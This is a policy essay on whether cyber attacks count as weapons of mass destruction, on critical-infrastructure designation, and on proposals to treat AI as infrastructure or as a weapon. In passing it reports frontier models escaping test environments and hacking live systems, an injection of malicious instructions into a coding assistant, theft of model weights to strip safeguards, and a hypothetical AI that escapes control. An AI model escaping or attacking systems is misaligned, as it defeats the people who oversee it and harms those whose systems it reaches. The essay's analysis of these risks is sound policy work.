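Stuxnet is the best-known cyber operation to break machinery. It reached the Natanz enrichment plant, changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the change from the operators. Iran replaced about a thousand centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The code also spread to some 100,000 computers worldwide but did almost nothing on them, because its developers had written it to act only on equipment configured like that at Natanz.

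On 23 December 2015, attackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened the circuit breakers. More than 230,000 people lost power in freezing weather, according to Herzog and colleagues. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. A year later, attackers used purpose-built code to cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity supply for roughly an hour.

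NotPetya did far more damage. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. The code soon spread beyond Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

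| Operation | Recorded damage | Recorded deaths | Designed as a weapon? | More than 1,000 casualties at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | None | Yes | No |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Power cut of up to six hours | None | Partly: attackers used the operators' own controls | No |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Power cut of about an hour | None | Yes | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | None | Yes, against data | No |

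Hatch concedes that Stuxnet fell short of being a weapon of mass destruction. NotPetya would qualify only under a definition that counts disruption or financial loss. Carter described a major cyber attack as one that threatened significant loss of life, destruction of property or "lasting economic damage". NotPetya arguably fits that description, though it caused far fewer than a thousand casualties.

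The closest match to the weapon Hatch fears appeared at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Attackers planted code in the safety system, which shuts the plant down before it explodes or leaks gas. The code caused a shutdown rather than an explosion or leak, and engineers found it. Simpler attacks have contributed to deaths. In June 2024 criminals locked the computers of a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and a hospital trust later found that a long wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death. The criminals wanted a ransom, and neither the design nor the scale of their attack resembled mass destruction.

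Wider research is consistent with this record. According to *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, decades of study have not found the death and destruction that early forecasters predicted. A Cato Institute paper on cyber actions between 2000 and 2016 likewise found few that sought a dramatic or decisive effect. In Ukraine, Russian hackers switched off parts of the grid for a few hours, whereas Russian missiles and drones wrecked much of it from October 2022.

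### Why code fits the category badly

The effects of a cyber attack are harder to predict than those of a nerve-gas shell, because the attacker's code depends on the target's software, which the defender may have updated the week before. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, two political scientists, wrote in Good Authority that a state might expect "cyber-Armageddon" and achieve very little. The damage is also often reversible, as the Ukrainian engineers and Maersk showed, although some of it, such as a wrecked centrifuge, is permanent.

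Inspecting cyber weapons is harder still. Chemical weapons inspectors based in The Hague could weigh the stockpiles that governments declared and watch technicians destroy them. Code can't be weighed, and deleting one copy doesn't prove that no others exist. Route Fifty's *Cyber weapons* (2015) describes reusable code as "a practically bottomless magazine". Governments also have good reason not to declare their cyber weapons. While a shell still works after an inspector has counted it, disclosing a secret way into a power station may make it useless, because the target can repair the flaw as soon as it learns of it.

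The same code may serve several purposes. A spy who wants to read a network's traffic and a saboteur who wants to shut the network down need much the same access, and a company testing its own defences uses similar tools. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a government could mistake espionage for an attack. Reinhold and Reuter (2021) argue that arms control needs a workable definition that separates cyber weapons from the much larger range of other malicious software. The chemical convention solved a similar problem with chlorine by defining a weapon by its purpose. That might work for the part of the code that does the damage, such as Stuxnet's instructions to the centrifuges, but it would not work for the means of entry, which may show no purpose until somebody uses it.

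In the *Law of War Manual*'s examples, the deaths come from the target, which is a reactor, a dam or an aircraft that crashes. The same was true of Sweden's example of an ordinary bomb dropped on a nuclear power station, and nobody concluded that ordinary bombs were weapons of mass destruction. If a bomber who breaches a dam is using a conventional weapon, it is hard to see why a hacker who opens its gates is using a weapon of mass destruction. A rule about attacking dams is better protection in both cases, and the 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions already restricts attacks on dams and nuclear power stations.

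Officials had a more self-interested objection. The 2014 National Defense University study raised the concern that a ban might constrain the United States before it had worked out how to use cyber weapons. *Cyber Threats and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Smith, 2021) reported the view of the university's centre for the study of weapons of mass destruction that the classification was not "warranted or advantageous for the United States at this time". An Air War College paper by Bray also argues that loose talk about cyber threats invites armed conflict and diverts money from the defences that would help most.

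Defenders of the label can reply that this evidence covers only what attackers have tried so far. China has placed malicious code in other countries' infrastructure, which Herzog and colleagues count as a reason to fear lethal attacks. If AI makes software flaws easier to find, more people will be able to get into such systems. But to flood a valley, an attacker with access to a dam's systems must also understand that particular dam and get past its mechanical safeguards and staff.

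The Pentagon has been moving towards using cyber weapons more. In September 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials had previewed a strategy emphasising offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. With those plans, the Pentagon has little incentive to stigmatise weapons in its own arsenal.

### The rules states chose instead

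The three examples in the *Law of War Manual* illustrate when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force, rather than define a weapon. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence against an "armed attack". Lawyers usually judge whether an attack is serious enough to count as an armed attack by its scale and effects, as the International Court of Justice did in 1986 in a case between Nicaragua and the United States.

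This test judges an attack by its effects and sets no fixed casualty threshold, and it suits cyber attacks better than the WMD category does. Opening a dam by computer counts the same as opening it with explosives. A government can respond to an attack that kills fifty people without first deciding whether the code is a weapon, which legal scholars still dispute. Its response must be necessary and proportionate.

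It is unclear whether a cyber attack that causes large financial losses but no physical damage gives rise to a right of self-defence. Herzog and colleagues describe a general consensus that only physical effects do, but note that the updated *Tallinn Manual*, a legal study by independent experts, suggests that severe disruption of infrastructure might be enough. NotPetya was an attack of this kind. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military for it in February 2018, but neither government treated it as an armed attack. The United States imposed sanctions the following month, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian officers over NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's grid.

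NATO says that a cyber attack on one member can trigger Article 5, its promise of collective defence, but allies have left the threshold vague, either on purpose or because they have not agreed on one. According to the European Leadership Network, a London-based security group, the alliance seems not to have seriously discussed how bad the attack would have to be.

Governments negotiated norms at the United Nations for conduct below the level of armed attack. In July 2015, experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms, one of which is that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure. Much of the norms' appeal is that they let every state keep its tools and require no weapons counts or inspectors. They are also easy to break, and the first cyber attack on Ukraine's power grid came five months after the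 agreement.

The next group of experts failed to agree in 2017, when members argued over self-defence and countermeasures. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, said it was time to try working in smaller groups of like-minded states. But all UN member states endorsed the norms in 2021, and in 2025 they agreed to set up a permanent forum. A treaty on cyber weapons of mass destruction would have required the same governments to agree on a definition, a threshold and a way to check compliance, when they had trouble agreeing on how existing law applied.

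### Nuclear threats against cyber attacks

In February 2018 the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, extended calculated ambiguity about nuclear retaliation beyond chemical and biological attacks to others that could include cyber attacks, without labelling them weapons of mass destruction. The United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The examples were attacks on civilians or infrastructure, at home or in allied countries, and attacks on nuclear forces or the systems that control them and warn of attack.

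The passage neither mentioned nor excluded cyber attacks. Its test was based on an attack's effects, its list was open-ended, and a large attack on a power grid fits the word "infrastructure". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* took the passage to include "a debilitating cyber attack". According to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018), the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, described the wording as a clarification of long-standing policy and called it "stabilizing".

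The Biden administration narrowed the language in its 2022 review, which said that nuclear weapons also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". That phrase could still include a cyber attack, though only an exceptional one. Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) explains that the second Trump administration chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review". According to Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), the officials leading it said in August 2026 that the policy on when the United States might use nuclear weapons would not change. The officials also want more low-yield weapons for limited use, but gave little indication of whether these would be for starting a nuclear exchange or only for responding to one.

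The argument for threatening nuclear retaliation against cyber attacks is that the alternatives are weak. Defenders cannot fix every flaw in complex software, sanctions have a mixed record, and the United States depends so heavily on computers that it may lose more than North Korea in an exchange of cyber attacks. But to carry out the threat, a president would have to use a nuclear weapon in response to a blackout that may kill people slowly or not at all, and investigators may need weeks to identify the attacker. An enemy may well doubt that a president would do this. A president who has made the threat also faces what Sagan calls the commitment trap, the pressure to carry out a threat in order to stay credible.

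The clause on nuclear command systems has a stronger rationale, because an attack that blinds those systems could be the first step in a nuclear strike. Acton's worry about espionage is also most relevant here, because an intruder who only wanted to read messages could look like one preparing to disable the arsenal.

### Whether the public sees an attack in the same way

Kreps and Schneider tested whether Americans judge an attack by its effects or by its means. They ran the experiment before the 2018 review appeared and published it in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2019. Schneider (2018) describes the design in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*. Almost 1,100 US citizens, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, read about an attack on an American power plant. The nine versions of the attack combined one of three means (a cyber attack,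 conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon) with one of three results (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout).

Kreps and Schneider reported in Good Authority that when an attack killed thousands, 42 per cent of respondents supported retaliatory air strikes if it was a cyber attack, compared with 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear. They suggested that people may be unable to picture a cyber attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, may doubt that anyone can identify the attacker, or may fear code less than bombs.

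The results are uncertain because the sample was small and Mechanical Turk workers are not a cross-section of the country. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, about 120 people read each version, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 12 points. The 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks is only just larger than that, although the researchers found a statistically significant difference between cyber and physical attacks with the same consequences. Also, 42 per cent is a lot of support for air strikes, and a president could probably increase it after a real disaster.

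Later experiments have mostly tested related questions. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed 2,028 people television news reports of cyber and conventional terrorism, and found strong support for retaliation against cyber terrorism only when it killed people. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 Americans, respondents were less willing to retaliate when they were less certain who was responsible, though the effect depended on which country they suspected and on their political party. This finding fits one of Kreps and Schneider's explanations. *Responding to Uncertainty* is more doubtful about the cause, noting that people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism.

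In an experiment by Herzog and colleagues, Americans preferred cyber strikes to conventional ones. This is not a replication, because respondents were judging strikes by their own side, and approving of a cyber strike differs from forgiving one. The result does count against the hope of a ready-made taboo against cyber strikes, which the political scientist Joseph Nye has argued for by comparing cyber with nuclear weapons.

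## Critical infrastructure: a category for things to protect

UN members relied on a threat category that names things to protect when they agreed that no state should knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure. A 2001 US statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition reverses an effect test, because an official has to estimate how much people would suffer if the thing stopped working, rather than how much harm it could do to them.

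The remedy also differs, in that a government offers the owner advice, intelligence and coordination, and seldom forbids anything. In the market town, the council would lend the pump's owner a padlock and pass on what the constable had heard about thieves, but would not confiscate the pump.

### From eight infrastructures to sixteen sectors

The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces the idea to the bombing campaigns of the Second World War. Allied planners looked for the factories and other sites whose loss would cripple the enemy's war economy. They had trouble identifying these sites, and the enemy often worked around the damage. Fifty years later, American officials asked which sites' loss would cripple their own country.

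In July 1996, fifteen months after the Oklahoma City bombing, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13010. It named eight infrastructures, among them electric power, water, banking and the emergency services, and set up a commission to study physical and computer attacks on them. In 1998 Clinton issued a directive that defined critical infrastructure narrowly, as systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government", and gave agencies five years to remove any serious weakness. Private companies owned much of the infrastructure, and under the directive officials were to avoid new regulation where they could.

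Congress wrote the present definition of critical infrastructure into the Patriot Act, weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before the attacks, the White House had treated infrastructure protection as separate from counterterrorism, and the two overlapped on less than half of one per cent of a $2.6 billion request for infrastructure protection. Afterwards officials redefined almost the whole field as counterterrorism, and the request for 2004 was $12.2 billion. They had borrowed the category of counterterrorism for infrastructure protection itself, and the change brought in a great deal of money. In August 2005 the levees of New Orleans failed during Hurricane Katrina, and the next year a government advisory task force argued that policy concentrated too much on terrorists.

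President Obama's 2013 directive covered "all hazards", including storms and equipment failure, and set the number of sectors at 16. In April 2024 President Biden replaced it with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which kept the 16 sectors. The memorandum confirmed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress had created within the Department of Homeland Security in 2018, as their national coordinator. The sectors include dams, nuclear reactors and hospitals, but also "commercial facilities", such as shops and hotels.

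### What designation brings

Each sector has a lead agency, such as the Treasury for banks or the Department of Energy for the power grid. Until 2025 it also had two councils, one of officials and one of companies, which could discuss weaknesses in confidence. For free, CISA scans a company's systems for flaws, monitors them for intruders and sends advisers to inspect its sites. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* adds emergency response and real-time threat intelligence to the list, and notes that designation influences how agencies ration these services.

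Designating a sector as critical infrastructure does not let its lead agency give orders, a power that has to come from a separate statute. Congress had given the Transportation Security Administration authority over pipelines, but for years the agency relied on voluntary standards. It issued binding directives only after criminals locked the Colonial Pipeline Company's computers in 2021 and disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. In July 2023 Congress let CISA's anti-terrorism rules for chemical plants expire. Chemicals remained one of the 16 sectors, but inspectors who had enforced the rules could now only offer advice.

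Some statutes attach legal consequences to the category. A 2022 law requires many companies in the 16 sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. The agency proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and was still finalising it in September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). Judges can also give a longer sentence to a hacker who disrupts critical infrastructure.

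Officials sometimes give the critical infrastructure category consequences that nobody planned. In March 2020 CISA published a non-binding federal list of workers it considered essential during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some states copied the list into their closure orders and used it to determine who could go to work.

There is little evidence on whether voluntary help makes infrastructure safer. A 2011 study that the Congressional Research Service cites found that companies decide on security mainly by weighing their own costs and benefits, and that many expected the government to pay for the wider damage from a terrorist attack. Congress's auditors found in 2023 that only one lead agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, had procedures for checking whether its efforts worked.

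### Election infrastructure

In August 2016, as evidence grew that Russian hackers were probing election systems, the homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, told state officials that he was considering designating those systems as critical infrastructure. The states run elections under the US Constitution, and several objected. Brian Kemp, then Georgia's secretary of state, saw the proposal as a pretext for federal control.

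Johnson waited until after the vote. On 6 January 2017, the day American intelligence agencies published their finding that Russia had tried to influence the election, he made election infrastructure a subsector of "government facilities". The subsector covers voter registration databases, voting machines, polling places, and the sites where officials store equipment and count votes. Johnson promised that the designation would not bring federal takeover, regulation or oversight. The next month the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members run elections in most states, passed a resolution opposing it. John Kelly, President Trump's first homeland security secretary, kept the designation.

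Elections fit the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure awkwardly. A broken voting machine does not cut off a supply such as water, and the definition does not mention democracy or public trust. Elections qualify only if "security" includes the country's confidence in who won. That reading is reasonable after a foreign power has interfered in an election, but it could also cover newspapers.

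The remedy suited the danger better. County election offices are often tiny, and most could not have paid for the services CISA gave them. In September 2017, almost a year after the election, the department told 21 states that Russian hackers had targeted them. By then federal and state officials were setting up a council where they could agree on who should warn whom. In 2018 the states gained a centre for sharing information about threats to elections. The federal government gained no power over how states held votes or counted them.

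Designation deserves only part of the credit. Thirty-three states had accepted the department's help before election day in 2016, when election systems had not yet been designated. In March 2018, Congress sent the states $380 million for election security under a 2002 law unrelated to critical infrastructure. Designation mainly added a permanent forum and a claim on CISA's attention. It also brought election systems under the UN norms against attacking other states' critical infrastructure.

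Few people in 2017 predicted that designating election systems as critical infrastructure would endanger the agency protecting them. In 2020 CISA passed reports of false claims about voting to social media companies, and Republicans accused it of helping to suppress lawful speech. That November the council's leaders and their industry counterparts issued a joint statement calling the election "the most secure in American history". Five days later Trump, who was claiming that fraud had cost him the election, dismissed CISA's director, Chris Krebs. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes a source who attributes the agency's later cuts to Trump's lasting anger over claims that the election was secure.

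In February 2025 the secretaries of state, who had opposed designation eight years earlier, wrote to the department to praise CISA's services to election offices, its briefings and the council. On 6 March the administration cancelled funding for the election information-sharing centre. A week later the department abolished the legal framework that had let all the sector councils meet in confidence. Election infrastructure remained a subsector. Designation had promised the states federal attention but gave them no legal claim to help, so a new administration could withdraw support without revoking the designation.

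### A refusal and a British designation

In February 2022, an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network. The attack also cut remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. Space companies had set up their own information-sharing centre in 2019. Members of two successive Congresses introduced bills to make space a critical infrastructure sector, and in 2023 a think tank that continued the work of a congressional cyber commission recommended the same.

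NSM-22 did not make space a critical infrastructure sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* reports that senior officials said space was already so much a part of other sectors that a separate one did not "make sense". They also rejected a sector for the bioeconomy (industries based on biotechnology) because its risks were "not unique enough". Satellite communications already belonged to the communications sector, so much of the space industry still counted as critical infrastructure but had no council of its own. Britain had made space a separate sector in 2015, which suggests that the number of sectors depends partly on administrative preference.

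On 12 September 2024 Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the first addition to the category since 2015. The government promised them priority access to its security agencies and a team of officials to watch for threats. If a centre holding hospital patients' records were attacked, for example, it said officials would step in to keep services going. The government also hoped to reassure investors, and in the same announcement it welcomed a proposed £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire.

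Designating British data centres as critical infrastructure put no new legal duties on their owners. Such duties needed a separate statute, as they had for American pipelines. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill that would require larger centres to meet security standards and report incidents.

### Whether more sectors mean less priority

The worry about dilution rests mainly on the Department of Homeland Security's national asset database, which held 160 assets in 2003. The department then asked the states for nominations. No state had a reason to nominate fewer sites, and by 2006 the database held 77,069 entries, including petting zoos and water parks. New York listed its subway stations individually, while San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as a single item. The department's inspector general could not be sure that the database included the truly critical sites.

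Congress ordered better procedures in 2007, and officials cut the priority list sharply. By May 2021 it had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier. Yet CISA and others told government auditors that the shorter list was also of little use. A short list can still give priority to the wrong assets, and a site's importance changes with circumstances.

Adding a seventeenth sector need not push anything down a ranking, because sectors are not lists of assets. But a new sector does need a lead agency, a plan and staff, which the government has struggled to supply for the existing 16. Some sectors' cybersecurity plans are more than a decade old, according to *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A 2013 study found that fewer than half the sectors had strong communities of companies and officials working together. Bob Kolasky, a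 former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that the sectors were "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning".

The agency that serves them has also shrunk. Axios reported in May 2026 that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, though it planned to hire more than 300 people. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Montgomery (2026) blamed the administration for cutting funds and closing forums for collaboration, and Congress for letting unrelated quarrels block legislation. If staff numbers stay fixed, advising a new sector will leave CISA's advisers less time for rural water companies. New money could change that, as it did after 2001, but designating a sector as critical infrastructure does not provide any.

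CISA has been moving away from defining critical infrastructure by broad sectors. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, the acting director, Nick Andersen, wants to concentrate on "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most harm.

### Two proposals for AI

Two Washington research and advocacy groups proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector in 2026, but they differed on what it should include. In June, American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) called for AI data centres to become the seventeenth sector. It would include only those that meet the threshold in a 2025 executive order on permits, which covers projects needing more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed an AI sector covering chip designers and factories, data centres, the companies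 that develop models, and the platforms that deliver them to customers.

Both cite attacks that have already happened. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In July 2025, an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. The drone strikes are weaker evidence for designation than they seem, because designating a domestic sector would not protect buildings in the Gulf. American Security Project acknowledges that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to American data centres abroad.

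CISA's four criteria for a new sector, which Americans for Responsible Innovation applies to AI, come from a 2021 report to Congress. The table compares both versions of an AI sector with a space sector.

| Criterion | Space | Large AI data centres | The whole AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its parts share a common function | Officials said no | Largely | Doubtful |
| Disruption would be debilitating | Yes | Probably | Uncertain, but more likely each year |
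| Existing arrangements do not manage the risk | Partly | Yes, outside federal work | Yes |
| It would gain from coordination | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly from intelligence |

The broad proposal has the most difficulty meeting the first criterion. A chip factory and a chatbot company have different owners, machinery and weaknesses, and the existing information technology sector already covers hardware manufacturers, software developers and service providers. The officials' reason for refusing space applies here almost unchanged. Andersen's position is similar. He accepts that data centres and communications networks are probably critical, but regards AI as something "generated and derived from" the infrastructure beneath it. Large data centres are easier to define because they have physical locations and metered utilities, although their operators often run ordinary cloud services alongside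 AI.

On the second criterion, Americans for Responsible Innovation relies heavily on usage figures. One survey found that 51 per cent of professional software developers use AI tools every day. But people can use a tool every day without depending on it, and the test of dependence is what happens when the tool stops. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to comply with the export order, its customers could turn to other models, and the country kept functioning. A hidden fault in one model that many companies have built into their own products is more worrying, because the products would all fail together and the companies might not notice at first.

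AI's case is strongest on the third criterion. The Federal Communications Commission and the Defense Department already supervise much of the space industry, while no agency has comparable responsibility for AI. American Security Project points out that no federal rule requires background checks for staff at commercial AI data centres or reports of break-ins. But the critical infrastructure category relies on voluntary measures, so it would not supply the missing rules. American Security Project says the lead agencies under NSM-22 can set minimum security requirements, but they can do so only where a statute authorises it. Both groups in effect concede this by asking separately for security baselines.

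The fourth criterion depends on which services are offered. Free scanning helps a county election office a great deal but is of little interest to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a company cannot, however, buy what the intelligence agencies know about foreign spies. It also cannot easily learn of an attack that a competitor would rather keep quiet, which is a good reason for a confidential forum.

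### Protecting the companies or protecting the public

The main objection to designating AI as critical infrastructure is that it would protect AI companies from attackers but do little to protect anyone else from AI. The 2001 definition supports this objection because it concerns the "incapacity or destruction" of a system. A model that helps a fraudster write convincing letters or gives a terrorist useful advice is neither incapacitated nor destroyed.

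A drafter could get closer by borrowing from the list of 55 "national critical functions", such as supplying water, that CISA drew up in 2018 and 2019. CISA defined these functions by the harm that would follow from their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction". A model that an intruder has tampered with, or that gives dangerous instructions to a power station, might count as corrupt or dysfunctional. But this definition is still about harm to the function, so it would not cover the fraudster.

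Supporters can reply that securing a laboratory protects the public. A frontier model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's supervision and try to remove its safeguards. Researchers at the RAND Corporation identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights. This is a good argument, because the laboratories' own safeguards do little good if a hostile government can copy the model. But it applies only to theft, not to what the company sells.

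They can also point to the law on incident reporting. Designation would help bring AI companies under it, and the government would hear about trouble sooner. But the law requires a company to report incidents that it experiences. In 2026, as CyberScoop notes, frontier models escaped from test environments and hacked live systems. On a natural reading, the hacked company would have to report the incident, if the law covered that company, but the company that built the model would not.

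A third reply is that designation can prepare the way for rules. The pipeline operators met voluntarily with officials for years before they received orders, and CISA drew on the sectors' voluntary plans when it decided which companies its reporting rule should cover. Officials who have met an industry regularly may write better rules for it. But in the pipeline case, a statute had already given the agency the power to issue orders, and the agency didn't use it until a fuel shortage pushed it to act.

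The remedies may also favour the industry in ways that have little to do with security. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the lead agency to coordinate financing and faster permits for new construction. American Security Project also wants faster permits, reasonably arguing that spare capacity helps when a centre fails. With federal designation, residents who oppose a data centre would be opposing something the government officially calls critical. Since 2017 more than a dozen states have raised the penalties for trespass or damage at sites they list as critical infrastructure, mostly after protests against oil pipelines. Those states keep their own lists, so federal designation would not automatically extend the penalties to data centres, but it would give legislators an argument for extending them.

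A data centre can also endanger the grid it depends on. The American Security Project warns that an attacker who controlled a data centre's workload could make its electricity demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, enough to set off failures in the surrounding grid. Free advice to the data centre would not be enough to protect its neighbours, and the government might need to impose requirements, such as limits on how fast its demand can change.

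Designation can still be useful. Nobody objects that calling nuclear plants critical infrastructure does not prevent meltdowns, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has binding rules for that. The same objection has force for AI because AI lacks such rules, and a government that had announced a new sector might feel less pressure to write them.

### Who would be in charge

A new sector needs a lead agency, and Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, expects agencies to fight over who leads one for AI. He told CyberScoop that the attempt to designate space as a sector was "as complicated as trying to find an owner", since the whole government has to agree on who leads. Under Trump, the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote *The Invisible Backbone*, prefers CISA, because it already coordinates across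 departments and AI will spread through all of them.

CISA's position is weak. Its acting director doubts that AI belongs in the category, and its strategic plan of October 2026 mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). The White House also left CISA out of its AI task force. Experts warned Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that without the agency the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. The government has given infrastructure defenders some of the benefit of frontier models without designating anything as critical infrastructure. S&P Global reports that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration announced in July, uses the models to find and pass on warnings.

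Companies may not need a new sector to enter the category. When the department abolished the old framework for confidential meetings in March 2025, it also closed the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory body whose members had included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. On 1 July 2026 it announced a replacement for the framework, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. According to Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026), its sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils advise the secretary through CISA's director.

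CyberScoop reports that ANCHOR-CI lets the director call meetings at short notice and add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could therefore put Anthropic or OpenAI in the information technology sector without a presidential memorandum or an agreement among departments. This would avoid the turf war and the need to define an AI industry. It would also leave the choice to one official and give outsiders little chance to object, though few would have reason to, because an advisory seat imposes so little on a company. Hayden and Kolasky both expect the government to cover the leading AI companies eventually, by one route or another.

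### Europe's opposite use of the category

The European Union has used critical infrastructure as a reason to restrict AI. Its AI Act of 2024 classes some uses of AI as *high-risk*, including as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The classification depends on the job the AI does. Software that monitors the pressure in a water main is high-risk, and so is a system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A chatbot that drafts the water company's letters is not, even if it runs on a far more capable model.

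The developer of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, use suitable data, keep logs, test its accuracy and resistance to attack, and design it so that people can oversee it. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of infrastructure systems check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. The act exempts components whose only purpose is cybersecurity, so a program that guards a power station's network is not covered, even though a fault in it could shut the station down. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

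This approach addresses a danger that the American proposals mostly leave out. In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the spread of AI through infrastructure with utilities' move onto the internet, which began in the 1990s and exposed them to cyber threats they are still struggling with. An AI error at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert, they write, but the failure of a control system could cut off power or water. They find few guardrails, and add that AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications.

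Europe's rule does not protect against an outside attacker who uses AI, or against the theft of a model. A separate EU cybersecurity directive addresses those dangers by requiring cloud and data centre companies to take precautions and report serious incidents. Being on the list of essential services therefore brings legal duties in Europe, while in the United States it mostly brings requests for voluntary cooperation.

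Human oversight is the part of the AI Act most likely to disappoint. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems cope with the kinds of uncertainty found in their training data but struggle with cascading failures, in which one breakdown causes the next. They propose limiting how much a system may do alone through four modes of oversight, depending on the complexity of the task and the severity of a mistake. But people can take over from a machine only if they still know the job. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a review of 74 studies in which people checked less well once an automated system offered them an answer, and Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace some of the workers who could have intervened. Operators who have approved a system's correct decisions for years may also be slow to notice a wrong one.

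## AI and mass destruction: three different claims

Proposals to classify AI as critical infrastructure treat it as something to protect. People who compare AI with weapons of mass destruction see it as the danger, and they may be making any of three claims. The first is that an AI system could itself be such a weapon. The second is that AI helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The third is that AI resembles nuclear weapons closely enough to need similar institutions.

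Speakers often move from one claim to another, but evidence for one may not support the others. If a chatbot taught a novice to grow anthrax, that would show that AI helps people make weapons, but not that AI is itself a weapon. A government that feared losing control of advanced systems might want an international inspectorate for AI even if no chatbot could help anyone make a biological weapon.

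### Whether an AI system can be a weapon of mass destruction

The table applies two definitions of weapons of mass destruction to three kinds of AI system. The first is the UN's 1948 definition, which includes later weapons of comparable destructive effect. The second is the main American criminal definition, in Section 2332a.

| System | UN definition of 1948 | Section 2332a |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm of armed drones that choose their own targets | Disputed, because it depends on how much effect is "comparable" | Yes, because of the explosives |
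| General-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot | No | No |
| Hypothetical system that escapes human control and kills on a huge scale | Doubtful, because nobody is using it as a weapon | No, though a germ or bomb it used might qualify |

The drone swarm is the strongest candidate under the UN definition. Kallenborn's baseline swarm of 1,000 drones, each with a hand grenade's worth of explosive, carries about 180 kilograms of it, slightly less than a thousand-pound aircraft bomb. The Hiroshima bomb had tens of thousands of times that explosive power. But most of a bomb's force goes into the ground and air, while each drone targets a person. If every drone killed its target, the swarm would kill far more people than the Tokyo sarin attack, and more than the 1993 American estimate for a missile-load of sarin. The swarm therefore qualifies if a new weapon only has to match the weakest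 weapon in the definition, but not if it has to come near an atomic bomb.

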